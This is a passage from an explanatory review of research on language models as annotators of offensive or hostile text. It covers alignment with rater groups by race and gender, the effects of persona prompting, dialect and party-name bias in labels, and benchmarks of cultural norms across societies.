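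To remove this effect, Occhipinti and colleagues kept one randomly chosen rating per group for each text and repeated the analysis. Most of the gaps for base models shrank greatly, and some reversed. The racial gaps for tuned models also shrank, but every tuned model was still closest to White raters. Researchers mostly use tuned models for annotation, so this is good evidence that the default is closer to White raters in these data. The result doesn't reliably show how large the gap is, and Occhipinti and colleagues interpret only the order of the groups.

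### How the same data give opposite answers

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on NLPositionality and found that the models matched White raters less often than they matched everyone else. Alipour and colleagues tested the same models on NLPositionality and found that the models' labels correlated best with White raters' labels. The difference must therefore come from how the researchers asked the question and analysed the answers.

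The choice of measure alone can produce such a conflict. Suppose a model labels a comment 2, and half of the raters in each of two groups agree. The other raters choose 3 in the first group and 5 in the second. Exact agreement is 50 percent for both groups, so an audit that counts matches finds no bias. A similarity score based on the distribution of ratings is 0.875 for the first group but only 0.625 for the second, because the model's label is three points away from half of the second group's ratings. However, such a score needs many raters per text, and the smallest groups rarely have them.

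An audit's result also depends on how it groups raters. Brown and colleagues compared White raters with all others combined, which can hide a gap that affects only some of the combined groups. In Schäfer and colleagues' data on offensiveness, GPT-4o was 0.22 points further from Black raters than from White raters and 0.09 further from Asian raters, but 0.11 points closer to Hispanic raters. Weighting each group by its number of ratings gives a combined gap of about 0.11, half the gap for Black raters.

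The combined group is especially hard to interpret in NLPositionality, where Brown and colleagues count 296 White raters and 766 others. Alipour and colleagues report that 62 percent of raters were White, but they include only Asian, Black, Hispanic and White raters. The most likely explanation is that most of the 766 belonged to none of those groups or did not state an ethnicity, which is plausible for volunteers from more than 80 countries. The prompts also differed. Brown and colleagues asked the models whether a post was toxic, while Alipour and colleagues asked whether it was hate speech, as the volunteers had been asked.

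The studies that agree are not fully independent, because every audit described so far, apart from the original NLPositionality study and the one on safety, used POPQUORN. Only 262 people rated its Reddit comments, and 65 of them were not White. If those 65 people were unusual, every audit that used their ratings would share the resulting error. Brown and colleagues' results on POPQUORN also show a closer match with White raters, so the papers' results conflict mainly on other datasets.

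A gap in ratings may also reflect a habit of choosing higher numbers, which could explain some of Black raters' scores in POPQUORN. In Occhipinti and colleagues' data, Black raters also rated tweets as more intimate than the average rater did. If such a habit is part of the cause, a model could understand a comment exactly as Black raters do and still be further from their scores than from other raters' scores. None of the audits separates this habit from a difference in how models and raters understand comments.

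The evidence best supports the view that language models' judgments of offensiveness are, by default, modestly closer to those of White raters than Black raters, with no consistent default by gender. This evidence comes from older or smaller models, so the leading models at the end of 2026 may behave differently. The proprietary models that Brown, Alipour, Schäfer and their colleagues tested date from 2024, and the open models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested have at most 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Among the tuned models, larger ones matched people better overall, but a model can improve for every group without closing the gap between groups.

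### Telling a model who to be

If a model's default labels are closer to some people's than to others', researchers can try demographic prompting. They tell the model that it is, for example, a Black woman aged 35 to 39, and ask for her rating. This works only if the persona moves the labels towards those of the people it describes.

Schäfer and colleagues tested the first requirement by giving GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet two kinds of persona. One kind was based on each rater's gender, race, age, occupation and education. The other was a placebo, with a height, a zodiac sign, a house number, a favourite colour and something the person enjoyed. The table shows how far, on average, each kind of persona moved the labels in either direction on the five-point scale.

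| Model and task | Demographic persona | Placebo persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, offensiveness | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, offensiveness | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, politeness | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, politeness | 0.21 | 0.19 |

Telling the models a person's star sign and house number changed the labels about as much as telling them the person's race and age. A change in the labels is therefore not evidence that a model has taken on a group's perspective. Schäfer and colleagues ran each experiment once, with the models' default randomness setting, so repeating the original prompt might have produced some of the same change.

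They argue that demographic personas nevertheless have a more systematic effect than placebo personas such as star signs. For example, Claude's average change on politeness rose from 0.16 for people aged 18 to 24 to 0.26 for people over 65. Some placebo results vary as much, with an average change on offensiveness of 0.17 for Pisces and 0.27 for Cancer. But the age effect is probably real, because it rises fairly steadily across ten age groups with at least 800 ratings each, whereas the star signs show no such order and had fewer than 400 ratings each. It shows that Claude treats older people as different, but not that its labels move closer to the ones older people give.

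Other researchers have compared the labels models give when assigned a persona with people's ratings. Huaman Sun and colleagues tested models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on POPQUORN and reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (2023). Schäfer and colleagues also cite Tiancheng Hu and Nigel Collier, who found that personas improved predictions slightly, especially when raters disagreed.

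Such an average can hide benefits for some groups and harm to others. Occhipinti and colleagues scored each model twice against the same group's ratings, once with no persona and once with a persona that described the group. The change in similarity shows whether the persona helped. For tuned models, the average change was close to zero, but five of the twelve improved, two stayed the same and five got worse.

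Personas made tuned models' answers more similar to those of White raters and men, and less similar to those of women, Asian raters and Black raters. Telling a tuned model to answer as a Black person lowered its similarity to Black raters by 0.033. On offensiveness alone the drop was 0.074, which is like moving 30 percent of the probability one point further away. For Black women the drop was 0.087, the largest effect in the study.

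Occhipinti and colleagues traced the losses to the direction in which a persona moves the ratings. A persona that works should shift a model's average rating by the difference between the group's average and the overall average. The table compares the shift with that difference for tuned models, in points on the five-point scale.

| Group and task | How far the group's ratings are from the average | How far the persona moved tuned models |
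|---|---|---|
| White raters, offensiveness | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Black raters, offensiveness | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.01 | +0.16 |
| Black raters, politeness | +0.11 | +0.01 |
| Asian raters, politeness | −0.11 | +0.12 |

The Black persona exaggerated a real difference in offensiveness ratings by about half, and the female persona produced a difference that barely exists among people. The Asian persona moved politeness ratings in the wrong direction. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the personas triggered stereotypes about who takes offence. Personas did less damage to politeness ratings, mostly because the models had rated emails as much less polite than people did, so almost any increase brought them closer to human ratings, whichever group the persona described.

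In base models, by contrast, personas raised similarity to every group, and 10 of the 11 models improved on average. Each of these models has a tuned version, so instruction tuning is a likely source of the uneven effects. Base models are still not a practical alternative, because they gained only 0.014 on average and, without personas, scored 0.077 below the tuned models. Larger models did not respond to personas any better than smaller ones.

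The wording of the prompt did not explain the harm. When the researchers presented the persona as an interview in which the model described itself in the first person, the effect on tuned models became negative for all sixteen groups. If a researcher asked a tuned model to label r/BlackPeopleTwitter as a Black reader would, the labels could therefore be further from Black readers' judgments and make the forum look more offensive than those readers think it is.

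### Asking a model to estimate what a group thinks

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, defend LLM annotators on different grounds. They ask a model what percentage of women would find a comment toxic, rather than asking it to answer as a woman. That percentage is a fact about a population, and one woman's label is only a rough guide to it.

Suppose that 30 percent of women would call a comment toxic. A single woman's label is either 0 or 1, so as an estimate of 0.3 it has an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. For a model, the average squared error is

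error = bias² + variance

where bias is how far its estimates are from the truth on average, and variance is how much they change from one run to the next. A model that always estimated 40 percent would have a bias of 0.1, no variance and an error of only 0.01. It would beat the woman's label easily, although she belongs to the group and the model does not.

Amin and colleagues used 120 online comments. For each comment, at least 50 men, 50 women and 50 non-binary people had said whether they personally found it toxic. Other people and several models then estimated each group's average answer. A single estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than a single person's estimate for all three groups. For women, it was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels. People tended to underestimate how many would find a comment toxic, and they were less accurate about other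 genders than about their own, especially when women guessed about men.

This result is compatible with the finding that personas do harm. Amin and colleagues asked models to estimate a group's judgements instead of playing a member of the group, scored averages instead of whole distributions, and mainly compared genders, between which other audits found little difference. Their standard is also easier to meet than it sounds. On the comment that 30 percent of women find toxic, a program that always answered "50 percent" would have a squared error of 0.04, making it about as accurate as averaging five women's labels. The program would do badly on comments on which nearly everyone agrees, so a model needs some real knowledge to succeed on all 120 comments.

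The advantage also shrinks when a researcher wants to describe a whole forum. If 400 randomly chosen members each labelled a different random comment, and 30 percent of their labels were "hostile", the standard error of that figure would be about 2.3 percentage points. Individual labels would be poor estimates, but their errors would largely cancel. But if a model's estimates were five points too high on average, the figure for the forum would be too, however many comments the model labelled. Amin and colleagues warn that a model can be consistently wrong, and they recommend regular checks by people.

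A model's bias is also hard to predict. Adding definitions and examples to the prompt changed the size of the bias and sometimes its direction. Turning on a model's reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering, often made the estimates worse. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, models tended to start by estimating how many people would object to a comment, then switch to deciding whether it met a definition of toxicity.

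Estimates became less accurate as groups became smaller or more specific. On DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations with more than 100 safety ratings each, one GPT model's error was larger for Black raters than for White raters, and it grew steadily as the researchers added traits to the description of a group. People also outperformed most of the models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. The regular members of a small subreddit are a far more specific group than any of these, and a model's training data may include little about what they find hostile. Amin and colleagues' results therefore support LLM estimates least for the communities whose members are hardest to recruit.

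## Experiments that vary the writer's dialect or political party

A language model can also label the same words differently depending on who seems to have written them. Researchers test for this by changing a cue to the writer's identity, usually dialect or political party, and checking whether the label changes.

This bias can exist even if a model matches every group of raters equally well. Suppose that Black and White raters judge the same comments and a model agrees with each group 70 percent of the time. An audit by rater group would find no difference, but the model might still label a complaint hostile when it contains "ain't" and harmless when it doesn't. The reverse is also possible, since a model that labels every blunt remark hostile treats all writers alike but will disagree with raters who like bluntness.

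In the cleanest experiments, a model labels two versions of a text that differ only in a cue to the writer's dialect or party. Any consistent difference between the labels must then come from the cue, so researchers can detect an effect without a gold label. They still need to argue that the difference is an error, because the writer's identity can change what a remark means, as it does with reclaimed slurs. Many dialect studies instead compare tweets by different people, which may also differ in subject, mood and swearing.

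### Dialect in human labels

Modern work on dialect began with human raters. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that features of African American English (AAE) correlated with toxicity labels in widely used datasets. Classifiers trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in AAE or its writer identified as African American. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) cites false positive rates as high as 46 percent for AAE.

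Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same problem across five sets of human-labelled tweets. Classifiers trained on each set put tweets in AAE into categories such as hate speech or harassment significantly more often than tweets in Standard American English (SAE).

Sap, Card and their colleagues also tested whether the raters contributed to the problem. They primed some raters by telling them which dialect a tweet was probably in. These raters were significantly less likely to call a tweet in AAE offensive. The tweets were the same, so at least part of the original bias came from how people read them. Raters' own politics and racial attitudes also affect how they score AAE.

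### Dialect in language models' labels

Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, repeated this kind of test with language models instead of human raters. They had models including GPT-4 and Llama-3 label seven hate speech datasets, then trained classifiers on the models' labels for each dataset. The classifiers assigned AAE tweets to categories such as hate, abuse and racism more often than SAE tweets, and had a higher false positive rate on AAE tweets.

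The result applies directly to researchers who train a cheaper classifier on an LLM's labels, as they may do when they can't afford to have the LLM label millions of posts. It tells us less about how much of the bias was in the LLMs' labels, because a classifier can add bias of its own. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* notes that a classifier can learn a false link between AAE and abuse even from perfect labels. This could happen if the abusive tweets in a dataset contain more AAE than the harmless ones.

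The false positive rate also depends on the gold labels, so if those labels have the bias that Sap and Card's team found, the rate would leave out some of the classifiers' mistakes.

Törnberg (2026) ran a more direct test in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asking 19 models from nine organisations to label matched texts. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Törnberg wrote 20 short messages expressing confrontation or frustration and 15 self-introductions, each in both dialects. The AAE versions used nine grammatical features, such as "ain't", double negatives, "gon'" for the future and "be" for habitual actions. None of the nine was a swear word, and the prompts did not mention race or dialect.

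| Question about the text or writer | Change in "yes" answers when the text is in AAE | Models that moved in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the message toxic? | +9 points | 18 of 19 |
| Is the message angry? | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the writer intelligent? | −18 points | 16 of 19 |
| Is the writer hireable? | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the tone professional? | −77 points | 19 of 19 |

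The change in ratings of professional tone is the largest but also the hardest to interpret. Törnberg argues that nothing in the grammar of AAE justifies it. But many employers use "professional" to mean standard English, and ratings that follow this convention accurately reflect a prejudice. The convention doesn't justify changes in ratings of anger or toxicity, which are supposed to measure what the writer feels or does.

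The gaps in toxicity and anger may be larger here than in ordinary use. The messages were all confrontational, and a dialect cue can affect ratings most when a text is borderline. Each prompt also mixed texts in the two dialects, so a model could compare them directly. For anger, the gap was statistically significant in only 9 of the 19 models, partly because there were only 20 pairs. No speakers of AAE rated the pairs, so it is unclear whether some double negatives made a message more emphatic.

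Names had much weaker effects than dialect. Törnberg's second experiment changed only the first name in short introductions such as "Hi, I'm {NAME}. I enjoy quiet moments at home." The models called people with Black names aggressive about 1 percentage point more often than people with White names, and self-disciplined 6 points less often. All 19 models rated people with Black names more hireable, by 3 points on average, whereas AAE lowered hireability by 31 points. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models against the kind of discrimination that auditors check most often. If so, a researcher who tests an LLM annotator by swapping names could wrongly conclude that it has no racial bias.

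Real tweets show a similar pattern for anger. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, collected emotion labels for 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half with many features of AAE. For those tweets, they treated only the labels from three Black raters who speak AAE as correct. GPT-4o mini wrongly labeled these tweets as angry 2.8 times as often as the rest, and it missed joy four times as often. Among tweets that contained no anger, SpanEmo, an older emotion classifier popular with researchers, labeled 60 percent of the AAE tweets as angry, compared with 25 percent of the others.

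Dorn and colleagues used different raters for the two kinds of tweet, which could create a false difference in error rates. For anger, this probably worked against their finding, because the Black raters saw anger more often than the other raters did. Using their labels as the standard should therefore have produced fewer false alarms. A bigger weakness is that about a quarter of the AAE tweets had only one rater.

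### Telling people and models the dialect

Okpala and Cheng also tried priming. AAE tweets received negative labels more often when the prompt included the dialect, whereas priming people had made such labels less frequent.

One possible reason is that naming the dialect gave people information the models already had. A rater who doesn't recognise AAE may take an ordinary expression for an insult, and naming the dialect suggests a more innocent reading. Törnberg's models reacted to the dialect without being told about it, so its name may have added little. Mentioning African Americans in a prompt about hate speech could instead make the model more likely to produce labels related to racism. Similarly, when Occhipinti and colleagues told models to answer as a Black person, the offensiveness ratings rose too far.

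People may also have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, in which case priming would have lowered the number of offensive labels without improving anyone's understanding. The two studies used different texts, label categories and prompts, so the contrast between people and models is only suggestive.

Neither result alone shows whether the labels became more accurate. Lower flagging rates are an improvement if the flags that disappeared were mistakes, but raters who excuse everything in AAE would miss real abuse. *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (Harris, Halevy et al., 2022) points out that Black women and Black LGBT people also face harassment from within the Black community. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) calls priming tricky. To use it, a researcher would have to compare primed and unprimed labels with the judgments of people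 who speak the dialect.

### Swearing and the problem of identifying dialect

Swearing could explain part of the difference between the dialects in studies of real tweets. Some words that sound harsh to outsiders are routine in AAE, including the reclaimed n-word and "ass" used for emphasis, as in "some random-ass bar".

Harris and colleagues measured the effect of such words on 50,000 tweets in AAE. They trained one classifier on a human-labelled dataset by Davidson and colleagues, and a second on a human-labelled dataset by Founta and colleagues. They then replaced each swear word in about 6,000 tweets with a milder one of similar meaning. The table adds together the labels "hate" and "offensive" for the first classifier, and "hate" and "abusive" for the second.

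| Tweets in AAE | Flagged by the Davidson classifier | Flagged by the Founta classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 29% | 25% |
| With swear words, original wording | 99% | 96% |
| The same tweets, reworded | 66% | 57% |

Rewording lowered the share of flagged tweets by 33 percentage points for one classifier and 39 for the other. Removing the n-word turned one friendly tweet into "Nah you my man bruh," and the first classifier changed its label from hate to offensive. Even so, both classifiers flagged the reworded tweets more than twice as often as AAE tweets in general. Some of the reworded tweets may have been harsher in content, and the rewording was imperfect. In a check of 50 tweets, it removed every swear word and kept the meaning in 78 percent.

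These figures show how much swearing contributes to flags on AAE tweets, but not how much it contributes to the gap between AAE and SAE. Measuring that would also have required rewording the swearing in SAE tweets. If their flagging rate fell just as much, swearing would explain little of the gap unless AAE tweets contained more of it.

The same limitation affects their result on grammar. Tweets with constructions such as "he be" or "ain't" were flagged about as often as the other tweets, and Harris and colleagues conclude that the grammar they examined had little effect. But all the tweets were in AAE, so those without these constructions probably had other features of the dialect. Törnberg compared each sentence with an SAE equivalent and found that grammar alone raised toxicity labels. Törnberg also tested LLMs, while Harris and colleagues tested small classifiers. Together, the two studies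 suggest that swearing explains a large share of the flags on real AAE tweets, while grammar has a smaller effect of its own on LLMs.

Researchers also have to decide which tweets are in AAE, usually without knowing who wrote them. Harris and colleagues kept tweets that a language model by Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues scored as at least 90 percent likely to be in AAE. They warn that some of the writers may be people outside the Black community imitating the dialect, often incorrectly. A strict cut-off also selects the most distinctive tweets, so a person who mixes AAE with standard English may face less bias than these results suggest.

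Dorn and colleagues scored each tweet for dialect density, the average strength of a list of features. In their data, the score correlated at 0.68 with the share of Black residents in the neighbourhood where the tweet was posted, which is good evidence that it measures something real. But the list includes the n-word and the "ass" constructions, so tweets with high scores tend to contain more swearing by definition, and a model that reacts only to swearing would seem biased against the dialect.

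Whether a model is reacting to friendly swearing or to grammar matters for the remedy, because teaching it to tolerate the swearing would leave its reaction to grammar unchanged. The difference may not matter much to a community whose members swear in this way, because the labels are wrong in either case. Dorn and colleagues found that these words influenced the labels of models and outsiders more than those of the Black raters.

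### Party names on political statements

Experiments on political bias can change the writer's stated identity by adding one word. In *LLMs as annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) used 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. Two GPT and two Llama models classified each statement as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. The models received each statement without a party name and with each of four party names, as in "We [Greens] stand for a modern and objective immigration policy."

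| Party name added | Change in "positive" labels | Change in "negative" labels |
|---|---|---|
| Greens (classed as far left) | +13.9 points | −10.9 points |
| Social Democrats (centre left) | +6.7 points | −5.6 points |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 points | +17.2 points |

The name of the centre-right People's Party also made labels slightly more negative. The experiment copied an earlier one by Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer, in which ten people labelled the same statements. Those people reacted to the Greens and the Freedom Party in the same directions as the models, but not to the two centrist parties.

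Whether the models are more biased than people depends partly on the calculation. In an earlier version of the paper, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers 2024), the Greens' name makes a positive label 22 percentage points more likely for people and 45.6 points more likely for models. These figures are for a statement of average positivity, where the models' chance of giving a positive label rises from about 14 to 60 percent. The 13.9 points in the table are an average over all the statements, many of which are so clear that no party name would change the label. The average is the better figure for a researcher who counts labels, while the larger figure shows how strongly the models rely on party names when the wording is ambiguous.

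Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect, and the names of the two left-leaning parties then made the labels even more positive. The effect depended on the subject. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers added party names to 200 statements from debates and press releases, mostly on less divisive issues, they found no systematic difference between parties.

Using the party name to interpret a statement is sometimes reasonable. "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants" could mean helping them or deporting them, and knowing the speaker's party makes one meaning more likely. But if a researcher uses the labels to test whether parties differ, the labels already depend partly on the party name, so the parties will look further apart than their words alone would justify. Naming a political subreddit in the prompt could have the same effect on the labels of ambiguous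 comments.

The newer *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) found smaller and less consistent effects in another task. Models checked 552 politically neutral claims in posts whose writers' profiles said "Proud Democrat", "Proud Republican" or nothing about party. The training that turns a base model into an assistant made Llama-3.1 70B and Tülu-3 70B doubt Republicans' posts more relative to Democrats' posts, by 0.021 and 0.064, but moved OLMo-2 32B the other way, by 0.024. Models in three families also judged Democrats' posts false less often than posts with no party listed, though this may be a reaction to writers disclosing something about themselves.

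### Political leanings in the labels themselves

A model can also favour one side when it has no cue about the writer. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) cites several studies in which language models lean left on a wide range of topics, and warns that a fixed leaning could under-represent some annotators' views. Such a leaning doesn't show how a model will label insults against either side, because a model that leans left on a political questionnaire may not show the same leaning when it applies a definition of hate speech.

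*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) gave language models left-wing and right-wing personas. Llama-3.1 8B flagged more hate speech with a left-wing persona than with a right-wing one, whichever side the speech attacked. In two larger models, Llama-3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-32B, each persona was more sensitive to hate speech against its own side. The experiment shows that political instructions can change labels in different ways, but it doesn't measure the bias of a model with no persona.

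Models can label a text's ideology by its topic rather than its position. *Media Bias Detector* (2025), which describes a tool for analysing news coverage, found that the tool's model associated climate change and women's healthcare with Democrats, and immigration and crime with Republicans, regardless of what the article argued. Such a model could therefore label a forum conservative when its members discuss crime to oppose long prison sentences.

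This kind of shortcut may also exaggerate relationships in the data. In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, Chatterjee (2026) estimated how much an article's sentiment towards a topic affected the ideology that annotators assigned to it. Labels from GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, used without further training, regularly produced larger effects than labels from human experts. Chatterjee concludes that, on partisan topics, such labels may reliably show whether an effect exists and its direction, but not its size.

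### Comparing a left-leaning and a right-leaning forum

Differences between political communities can be small enough for a modest bias to erase them. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) reports toxic content in 18.9 percent of left-leaning posts, 21.4 percent of right-leaning posts and 4.0 percent of neutral ones. Suppose that a researcher gets the first two figures from two political forums, using a model that catches 80 percent of toxic comments in both. The Rogan–Gladen correction then gives the true rates for any assumed false positive rates. If the model wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless comments in the left-leaning forum and 8 percent in the right-leaning one, the true rates are

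left: (0.189 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 18.5 percent

right: (0.214 − 0.08) / (0.80 − 0.08) = 18.6 percent

The forums are equally toxic, and the whole measured gap comes from the model. The table compares this case with two others that would produce the same measurements.

| False positives, left forum | False positives, right forum | True rate, left | True rate, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 18.5% | 21.9% |
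| 5% | 8% | 18.5% | 18.6% |
| 8% | 5% | 15.1% | 21.9% |

If the bias is against the left-leaning forum, the true gap is almost 7 points, nearly three times the measured gap. Overall accuracy would be almost the same in all three cases, and *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) warns that overall accuracy can hide one-sided errors by LLM annotators.

The party-name experiments concern views on immigration and whether claims are true, not toxicity, so they can't show which row is closest to the truth. The likely direction of the bias is clearer for dialect. Törnberg's 9-point gap in toxicity labels is three times the difference assumed here, although it comes from confrontational messages. If one forum's members wrote mostly in AAE and the other's in SAE, a measured gap of 2.5 points against the first would be weak evidence that its members were more toxic. The researcher would first have to check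 harmless comments from each forum separately, with raters who know the dialect.

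## Comparisons with surveys of norms in different societies

An LLM annotator could treat one culture's norms as universal. For example, it could apply an American idea of politeness to comments from India or Brazil, even if nothing in the text hinted at who wrote them. Researchers test for this by prompting models to estimate how people in different societies judge the same behaviour, then comparing the estimates with surveys.

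### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) make the broadest comparison in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. Their benchmark was the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated the appropriateness of 15 behaviours, such as arguing, flirting and swearing, in each of ten situations, such as at a party. The rating scale for these 150 scenarios ran from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate).

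The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to imagine that a number of people from a named society had rated a scenario, and to estimate their average rating. Each model did this five times for every society and scenario.

Within a society, the models' estimates of what people find acceptable correlated strongly with the survey averages, at 0.83 to 0.87 across the scenarios. Their estimates of how societies differ were much worse.

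| Model | Size of differences between societies, compared with the survey | Correlation with the survey across societies | Average rating, compared with the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | −0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | −0.44 |

The first column of figures compares the spread of the estimates across societies with the spread of the survey averages. The second measures how well a model identified which societies were more accepting of a given behaviour. Correcting for sampling noise raises the figures in the first column to only 47–54 percent and those in the second to only 0.26–0.40. The last column shows that every model rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did.

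When people in a society rated a behaviour one point more acceptable than the average society did, the models' estimates typically rose by only 0.2 to 0.4 points, which understated the differences between societies. Within each society, the models spread their ratings more widely than people did, exaggerating the difference between good and bad behaviour, so avoidance of extreme numbers does not explain the result. Eriksson and colleagues could not tell whether the models lacked the knowledge or the prompts failed to draw it out.

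Prompts for labelling comments usually name no society, so the researchers also collected ratings without naming one. For three models, these default ratings were closest to the same model's estimates for the United States. Claude's were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. The default ratings were less close to the norms Americans reported in the survey than to the models' estimates of those norms. When the researchers ranked the 90 societies' survey results by closeness to each model's default ratings, the United States came between 4th and 24th.

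In a test on 16 societies, writing the prompt in the survey's own language raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12, but every model still understated the differences. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the models reproduced the difference between their answers, whether prompted in English or Arabic.

### Vulgarity and the student samples

The survey also asked what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would see as its main problem, such as being vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless. The models were best at telling societies apart on behaviours that people called vulgar. GPT-5's average correlation with the survey was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for swearing, but only 0.23 for shouting in anger, 0.16 for arguing and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-5, registered it as a prediction, and confirmed it in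 the other three models. The models had no such advantage on behaviours that people called inconsiderate.

The researchers suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgarity, which gives models more to learn from, but they call this explanation provisional because the survey covered only 15 behaviours. If the pattern extends to online comments, an LLM annotator may be better at judging where swearing gives offence than where arguing does.

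The survey samples do not represent whole nations. On average, 70 percent of a society's participants were students, and the average age was 28. Eriksson and colleagues point out that the samples' answers about belief in God, freedom of choice and gender equality nevertheless correlated with those from nationally representative surveys at 0.73 to 0.85. The students' average ratings also correlated with those of the full samples at 0.98, although this is partly inevitable when most participants are students. Having GPT-5 estimate the ratings of university students specifically was a more informative check, and it raised the correlation between the model's estimates and the survey ratings only from 0.28 to 0.30.

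So a mismatch between the people named in the prompt and the people surveyed is probably not the main cause of the models' poor results. But some of the measured differences between societies may reflect how each site recruited its participants. In that case, the models understate the real differences by less than the table suggests.

### Telling local norms from universal ones

In *SCOPEBENCH*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models can tell whom a norm applies to. Their benchmark contains 2,348 norms specific to one of 49 countries, such as not sticking chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice, and 975 that they class as universal, such as the ban on torture. They evaluated 21 models from seven developers on four tasks.

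| Task | Local norm treated as universal | Universal norm treated as local |
|---|---|---|
| Label the norm "universal" or "specific" | 1–8% | 0.2–70% |
| Choose between four countries, "universal" and "none of the above" | 2–13% | 1–22% |
| Say whether the norm is specific to each country, one at a time | 3–33% | 0–2% |
| Judge a statement that misdescribes the norm | 4–17% | 48–87% |

The ranges run from the best model to the worst. The last row leaves out Claude Haiku 4.5, which often refused that task.

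Models that treated one culture's norms as universal would have high error rates in the first column, and most of its figures are low. The exception, Llama 4 Maverick's 33 percent, is hard to interpret. In the task with one country at a time, Liang and colleagues counted an error whenever a model linked a local norm to any country other than its source. But a model that links a Japanese custom to South Korea as well has not called it universal, and might be right. The models also differed in how readily they linked norms to countries at all. Llama 4 Maverick failed to link 34 percent of local norms to their source country. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to link 78 percent, and linked only 3 percent to a wrong country.

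For the last task, GPT-5.5 wrote 5,671 statements that presented a local norm as everyone's duty, a universal norm as one culture's custom, or a local norm as another country's. Each model then judged whether the statements were accurate, and GPT-5.5 graded the answers. Liang and colleagues call an answer harmful if it accepts the false statement or adds a new error. Depending on the model, 29 to 51 percent of answers were harmful, and this rate barely correlated with accuracy on the first task (0.09). The six models with at least 97 percent accuracy on the first task gave harmful answers 40 to 42 percent of the time.

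These results are compatible with those on everyday norms. Recognising that a rule about chopsticks is local takes different knowledge from estimating how much less acceptable it is to argue at a party in one society than in another. A model can correctly identify many famous customs and still rate ordinary behaviour by nearly the same standard for every society.

### The dispute over which norms are universal

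The second column of the table depends on which norms should count as universal. Liang and colleagues appeal to human-rights instruments, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and to cross-cultural ethics standards. Governments of very different societies have ratified human-rights treaties, so the choice doesn't rest only on the researchers' own morality. But a government's signature doesn't show that its people share the norm. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that people in some philosophical and legal traditions dispute that certain protections bind everyone regardless of local custom.

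However, human-rights instruments and international law supplied only 176 of the 975 universal norms. Another 647 came from datasets for AI safety and ethics, 100 from medical ethics standards and 52 from theories of human values. The defence based on ratified treaties does not apply to the 647 norms from AI datasets, which may reflect the morals of whoever wrote them.

"Universal" can also mean either that nearly every society accepts a norm or that the norm binds every society, whether or not people there accept it. Liang and colleagues use the second meaning and define universal norms as those from which no cultural context exempts anyone. But their prompt for the first task said that a universal norm "applies broadly across most human societies". Some of the norms come from the UN convention on discrimination against women. Given that prompt, a model could reasonably label such a norm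 as not universal because many societies don't uphold it, and the benchmark would count that answer as wrong.

This ambiguity probably doesn't explain most of the errors. Two people who relabelled 100 of the norms from scratch agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.78), and their final answers matched the benchmark's labels 94 percent of the time.

The benchmark also leaves out the hardest cases. Three reviewers checked each of 4,345 candidate norms, and Liang and colleagues discarded 1,022 because fewer than two reviewers confirmed the proposed label. Many borderline cases concerned hospitality, religious diets or respect for family, where a widely shared value takes a local form. Rudeness is similar, since people nearly everywhere object to insults but disagree about what counts as one. ScopeBench is therefore least informative about norms of this kind, which matter most when researchers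 label hostility.

### Why national norms may not predict labels

Estimating a national average is a different task from labelling a post. A model that estimates Algerian norms poorly might still label an Algerian comment correctly because the replies show that nobody took offence. A model might also estimate those norms well but not use them when its only instruction is to decide whether a comment is hostile.

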